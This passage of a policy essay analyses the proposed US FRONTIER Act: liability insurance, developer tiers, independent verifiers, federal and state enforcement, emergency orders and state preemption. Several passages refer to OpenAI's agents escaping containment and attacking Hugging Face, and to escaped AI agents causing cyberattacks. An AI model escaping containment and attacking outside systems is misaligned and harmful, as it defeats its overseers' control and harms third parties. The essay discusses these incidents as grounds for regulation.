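A liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. If courts decide that chatbots aren't products, that the First Amendment protects their output, or that a user's crime breaks the chain of causation, the insurer will owe less and charge less. In the $50 billion example, if victims had only a 20 percent chance of winning, the premium for the first $30 billion would fall from $30 million to $6 million, and the insurer would have a fifth as much incentive to demand better security. A legal shield like the one in SB 813 would further reduce that incentive for the harms it covered.

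A legislature that requires insurance therefore also has to decide when developers are liable. It could make them strictly liable for certain harms, such as damage done by an escaped model, so that victims wouldn't need to prove carelessness. Price-Anderson does something similar by making nuclear operators give up most of their legal defenses after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence." But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides which accidents qualify, and it decided that the Three Mile Island accident did not qualify.

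The law would also have to stop insurers from excluding the most serious dangers. Under a loosely written statute, a developer might meet the insurance requirement with a policy that covered wrong answers from a chatbot but not cyberattacks by escaped AI agents.

If liability law were sound, compulsory insurance would rely less on officials than licensing does. Injured people could start claims themselves, and a solvent insurer would owe the money even if the developer went bankrupt, as Character.AI did. An insurer could refuse to renew a careless developer's policy whatever the president thought of the company. Officials would still have to penalize uninsured developers, but they would only need to check for a certificate. States do most insurance regulation in the United States, so a president couldn't stop those checks by replacing one federal official. Congress could still weaken the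 whole system by limiting what developers owe.

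## The FRONTIER Act: a federal bill with several enforcers

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives that Congress hasn't passed, would make large AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The very largest developers would also have to hire licensed verifiers. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could both sue over violations, and the Commerce Secretary could order a company to stop developing or using a dangerous model. In return, states would lose the power to enforce their own laws on several of the same subjects.

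### From the June draft to the July bill

The bill began as a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The Institute for Law & AI says the draft took months of intense negotiation. The text, U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is dated June 2, ten days before the Commerce Department's export order against Anthropic. The draft covered much more than frontier safety. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes, for example, that it would have extended a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information through fiscal 2035.

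The Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft's safety duties closely tracked the laws in California, New York and Illinois. State officials could also enforce the federal version. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the draft would create one standard with multiple enforcers, "so the federal government isn't a single point of failure." If the Justice Department ignored a violation, a state attorney general who answered to different voters could still sue.

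Groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and two more members from each party introduced a narrower bill with only the frontier rules. OpenAI's agents had just escaped and attacked Hugging Face. One sponsor, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, cited the escape as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors," as quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the draft, supported the new version in August, according to Capitol Releases.

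| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Federal administrator | The Commerce Department's AI testing unit | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Budget | Authorizes $100 million a year | Authorizes no money, apart from fees to cover registration |
| Who must hire an IVO | Every large frontier developer | Only very large ones |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
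| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Emergency orders | No | Yes |
| Preemption | State laws on AI model development, for three years | State laws on three catastrophic-risk subjects, with no end date |

Dropping the whistleblower protections is hard to explain. The July bill lets any member of the public report an incident to the government in confidence, so an employee could do so, but the bill wouldn't stop the company from firing them for it.

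### Who is covered and what they owe

The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents |
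| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; commission a yearly audit; register; send the government summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in 36 months | Hire an IVO, which reports at least every six months |

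The lowest tier has no revenue threshold, so a well-funded company with nothing to sell would still have to report incidents.

The FRONTIER Act defines incidents more broadly than California's SB 53 because it includes "loss of control" even when no one is hurt or killed. A developer would therefore probably have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face within 72 hours, as long as the escaped model was trained with enough computing power. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and a developer could argue that it never lost control of an agent that briefly reached a blocked website.

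IVOs would judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do. The IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate changes before the Under Secretary receives it. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will respond, and the IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether the planned response is enough.

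A developer can be fined for not hiring an IVO, refusing it access or misrepresenting its own response, but the bill sets no fine for failing the IVO's assessment. It also sets no penalty for a developer that honestly says it won't follow a recommendation, although the Under Secretary could write rules that require corrective action. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), similarly objects in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill leaves the initial decision to release a risky model with the company that profits from it.

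IVOs would have little to lose financially from a bad assessment. Nobody could sue an IVO over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for a death or serious injury that resulted from the IVO's willful misconduct. An IVO could still lose its license, but the threat of losing theirs didn't keep Gujarat's auditors honest.

### Federal and state lawsuits

A developer that breaks the reporting or verification rules would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation, so a 90-day violation could cost up to $90 million. The US Attorney General could sue for the penalty and ask a judge to order compliance. So could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the federal reports.

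A state official would normally notify the Justice Department before suing. The US Attorney General could then join the state's case and appeal a ruling. The bill doesn't say whether the federal government could also dismiss the case. The same gap led to the dispute over the NAACP's suit against xAI.

The federal government could stop a state more simply by suing the company itself. If the US Attorney General sues first, no state can sue the same company over the same violations while that case is pending. If a state sues first and the US Attorney General follows, the state's case is put on hold. The hold ends if the federal case is dismissed without a binding decision on the merits.

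Trahan's office compared the June draft's shared enforcement to that of the federal law on children's online privacy and the Clean Air Act. The July bill's version is weaker than either law's. The children's privacy law blocks new state suits during a federal case but lets existing ones continue. Unlike the Clean Air Act, the July bill doesn't require the government to pursue its own case diligently.

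State enforcement of federal law could also face a constitutional challenge. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court objected to a gun law partly because state officers would carry out a federal program without meaningful presidential control, and *Trump v. Slaughter* has since strengthened the president's claim to that control. The challenge would probably fail because the gun law forced state officers to take part, whereas state attorneys general would choose whether to enforce this bill, as they have for decades with other federal statutes.

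### How an emergency order would work

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The Secretary would have to put the finding in writing, with the facts and main reasons behind it. The order would have to describe the restrictions, the conditions for lifting them and any correction that would remove the danger.

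The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order is issued. The Secretary could skip this step if the danger is too imminent, but would have to explain why in writing.

| Days after the order is served | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
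| 10 | Last day for the company to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | The Secretary must decide the dispute, if the company asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

At the hearing, the Secretary must show the company the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The presiding official may be someone the Secretary picked. After the hearing, or if the company never asks for one, the Secretary can issue a final order lasting up to 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts, and the Secretary can't issue a second provisional order unless the facts have materially changed.

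Only the federal district court in Washington could review a final order. It would have to set a schedule within ten days and could strike the order down if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force during the review unless the court suspended it. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

Four congressional committees would receive a copy of every order within three days of its issue, and a report twice a year on how the Secretary had used the power. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but would not have to publish provisional ones.

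No other federal official, including the president, could use any other route to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Such a restriction would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it.

### If an administration won't enforce the law

Some duties would apply even if federal officials did nothing. Large developers would have to publish frameworks and commission audits within a year of enactment, whether or not the Under Secretary had written any rules. A state could sue a company that failed to do either. It could also ask a judge to enforce a promise in the company's framework, such as not to release a model that fails a particular test.

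Several states that decide independently whether to sue could provide a strong deterrent. Suppose a company gains $20 million from a 90-day violation. The chance of detection is 0.5, a case has a 0.8 chance of success, and the Justice Department never sues. If three states each have an independent 0.5 chance of suing, the chance that at least one does is 0.875. With a $90 million penalty, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.875 × 0.8 × $90 million, or $31.5 million. This is more than the $20 million gain, so the company does better to comply.

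Now suppose the Justice Department sues whenever someone detects the violation, and settles for $2 million. If the settlement counts as a binding decision on the merits, it probably ends the states' cases too, and the expected penalty falls to $1 million. An administration that wanted to protect a company would therefore help it more by suing than by staying out. But it could protect the company only from the violations named in its complaint, so a state could look for others.

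Federal officials could also obstruct the states before anyone sued. State attorneys general would opt in through the Under Secretary's regulations, but the bill says only that the Under Secretary "may" write them. Courts can order an agency to issue a rule that a statute requires by a deadline, but they are much less likely to order an optional one. If the Under Secretary wrote none, a state could still argue that the statute itself gave it the right to opt in, and a court might agree.

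The verification system is easier to block. A very large developer doesn't have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary has licensed one with room for new clients. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules but no deadline for granting a license. A rejected applicant could sue, which is some protection, but an administration could still delay the system for years without obviously breaking the law.

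The Under Secretary could also shrink the law's coverage by raising the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, after taking public comments and justifying the increase. Lowering them would take a new act of Congress. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so the computing threshold may have to fall to keep covering the same dangers.

Nobody could make the Secretary issue an emergency order. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary wouldn't have to act on it. States couldn't issue such orders themselves.

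### If an administration targets one company

After the June export order, LawAI wrote that the lack of due process for Anthropic was a serious problem that Congress should fix as soon as possible. The July bill would fix much of it. The Secretary would have to give reasons, show the company the evidence and let the order expire unless it was still justified. A company challenging a final order could also argue that the Secretary had arbitrarily ignored a rival's equally dangerous model, which it couldn't argue under export law.

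But the bill offers much less protection during the first 45 days. No court could review a provisional order until a final order replaced it. If the Secretary lifted the provisional order early or let it lapse, a court might never examine the reasons for it. The order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a similar order could begin and end before any court could review it.

The act makes an exception for constitutional claims, but the exception may not cover retaliation, the claim a targeted company most needs. It lets a company argue that the emergency section, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution. Anthropic beat the Pentagon in California by proving that officials had punished it for its speech, which was an objection to those officials' conduct rather than to the statute they used. Judges might hear such a case anyway, because they are reluctant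 to read a law as barring constitutional claims. The sponsors could remove the doubt by adding retaliation claims to the exception.

The duty to assess a model technically before a final order also has a loophole. It applies only if the Secretary has published methods for doing so, so a Secretary can avoid it by publishing none. This administration has already refused to publish its testing framework.

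The rule against using other federal powers blocks only actions based wholly or substantially on imminent catastrophic risk. An official could avoid it by citing espionage, unreliable supply or a smaller cybersecurity risk, and use export controls or procurement law as before. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic was about whether it could trust the company as a supplier, so the bill probably wouldn't have stopped it. A developer could argue that the stated reason was a pretext, but would have to prove that in court. The rule would also do little about informal requests that companies accept, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

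Even without an emergency order, the Under Secretary could pressure a single very large developer by requiring extra assessments at any time or by threatening its IVO's license. The Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, with no Senate confirmation or fixed term, and the president can dismiss the Secretary. This chain of command would control the rules, licenses and emergency orders, and would settle disputes over how much of an IVO's report the company may withhold from the public.

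### The dispute over state laws

The July bill would bar states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in disclosing catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The word "new" fits that aim poorly, because a state could argue that SB 53 was already in force and therefore not new. A court would probably side with the sponsors, because their purpose is clear.

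The June draft would have displaced a wider range of laws than the July version, including a California statute that makes developers summarize their training data. That statute would probably survive under the July version because it isn't about catastrophic risk. But the July version's preemption is permanent, while the June preemption would have expired after three years, which would have forced Congress to return to the subject.

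Supporters want one national rule. Scott Peters, a California Democrat and one of the sponsors, says the bill would provide uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork." Concern about a patchwork is reasonable for future laws but less persuasive for the three existing ones, which are so similar that a developer can comply with most of their requirements using the same documents.

Carson objects that preemption would begin immediately, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. The gap affects simpler duties too. California would lose the power to enforce SB 53's framework requirement the day the bill became law, but the federal requirement wouldn't apply until a year later. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports. Delaying preemption of each state duty until its federal replacement was working would close this gap,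 and I can't see any legitimate interest of developers that it would harm.

He also worries that courts could read the preemption broadly enough to reach laws protecting patients and consumers. The bill preserves laws that don't single out AI developers, and laws that protect children. So California's nuisance and unfair competition suit against OpenAI should survive, although the state could no longer use a violation of SB 53 to prove that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful.

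The exchange would clearly benefit the states by letting them seek SB 53's maximum fine for each day of a violation. But the US Attorney General could put a state's case under the federal bill on hold by filing a suit, whereas no federal official can do that to a case under SB 53. States would also depend on federal officials for much of their information, since only the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General have a clear right to see an IVO's full, unredacted report.

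The bill's preemption of state laws might also outlast the federal duties meant to justify it. The bill has no clause making the preemption depend on those duties, so a court could strike down the federal disclosure rules as compelled speech and leave the ban on state laws in place. Developers would then not have to make such disclosures to anyone.

### The November update

Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19 and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The exact wording will matter a great deal, since the July summary described states as enforcers of the act but left out the rule that lets a federal suit freeze state suits. It also omitted the IVOs' immunity from lawsuits.

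The most useful changes to address non-enforcement would be to let states opt in without waiting for federal regulations, and to pause a state's case only while the Justice Department is diligently pursuing its own. To protect against selective enforcement, a company needs early access to a judge, even if the hearing is private and the bar for suspending the order is high. On preemption, the update should be judged by when it starts and how long it lasts, as well as by which laws it displaces.

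*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August, after the Hugging Face attack, another sponsor, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models. The July bill requires a company to report a model's escape and to follow its own framework, but it sets no minimum standard for test environments.

### The Senate draft and Amodei's proposals

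In September, Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that took a different approach, but they hadn't published a text. According to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

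A duty of care would cover carelessness that reporting requirements miss, such as a badly isolated test run by a company that published every report the FRONTIER Act requires. But a court would have to decide how much care is enough, possibly years after the test. How effective the Senate's version would be under an administration uninterested in enforcing it depends mostly on who could sue. If only the Justice Department could, the broad duty would be easy to ignore.

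In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

The fixed waiting period would apply to every developer that reached the same point, so it would give an official less freedom to punish one company or excuse another than the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would. Someone would still have to decide what counts as "much stronger." Amodei's proposed power to block training would restore that discretion, and would need limits at least as strict as those on an emergency order.

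### Lobbying, political money and regulatory capture

Developers have pressed for federal rules in different ways. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to give companies relief from state AI laws if they voluntarily cooperated with federal testing. By August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, it was asking California to strengthen SB 53.

They and their investors are also spending heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that wants light national rules in place of state ones, reported raising $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. By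 then, Meta had committed about $65 million to its own groups for state elections.

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," as Axios reported in December. The charge has some basis, because Anthropic can pay for evaluators and wait through a long approval process more easily than a new competitor can. Yet a company can favor a rule that helps it and still be right about the danger. A better test is whether the rule would bind the company that proposed it, and a waiting period for the strongest models would bind Anthropic before almost anyone else.

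The FRONTIER Act does fairly well on that test. Its most expensive duties fall on a handful of very large companies, and a startup that never trains a frontier model has no duties under it. The risk of capture is greater in the decisions the bill leaves to officials. The Under Secretary would decide what a framework must contain, who is independent enough to be an IVO and whether to raise the thresholds. The largest developers would have the most detailed advice to offer on all three. The preemption clause would also benefit them from the first day, whatever the later rules require.

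### Before the new Congress

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no further action as of early September. Subramanyam had wanted a committee vote in September. On September 16, Trahan and fellow Democrat Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders, which Trahan's office announced in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). The bill doesn't appear to have left committee since.

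The FRONTIER Act will die if it hasn't passed by the time the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it and start over with new committees. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, so a reintroduced bill would displace three state laws already in force, compared with one for the July version.
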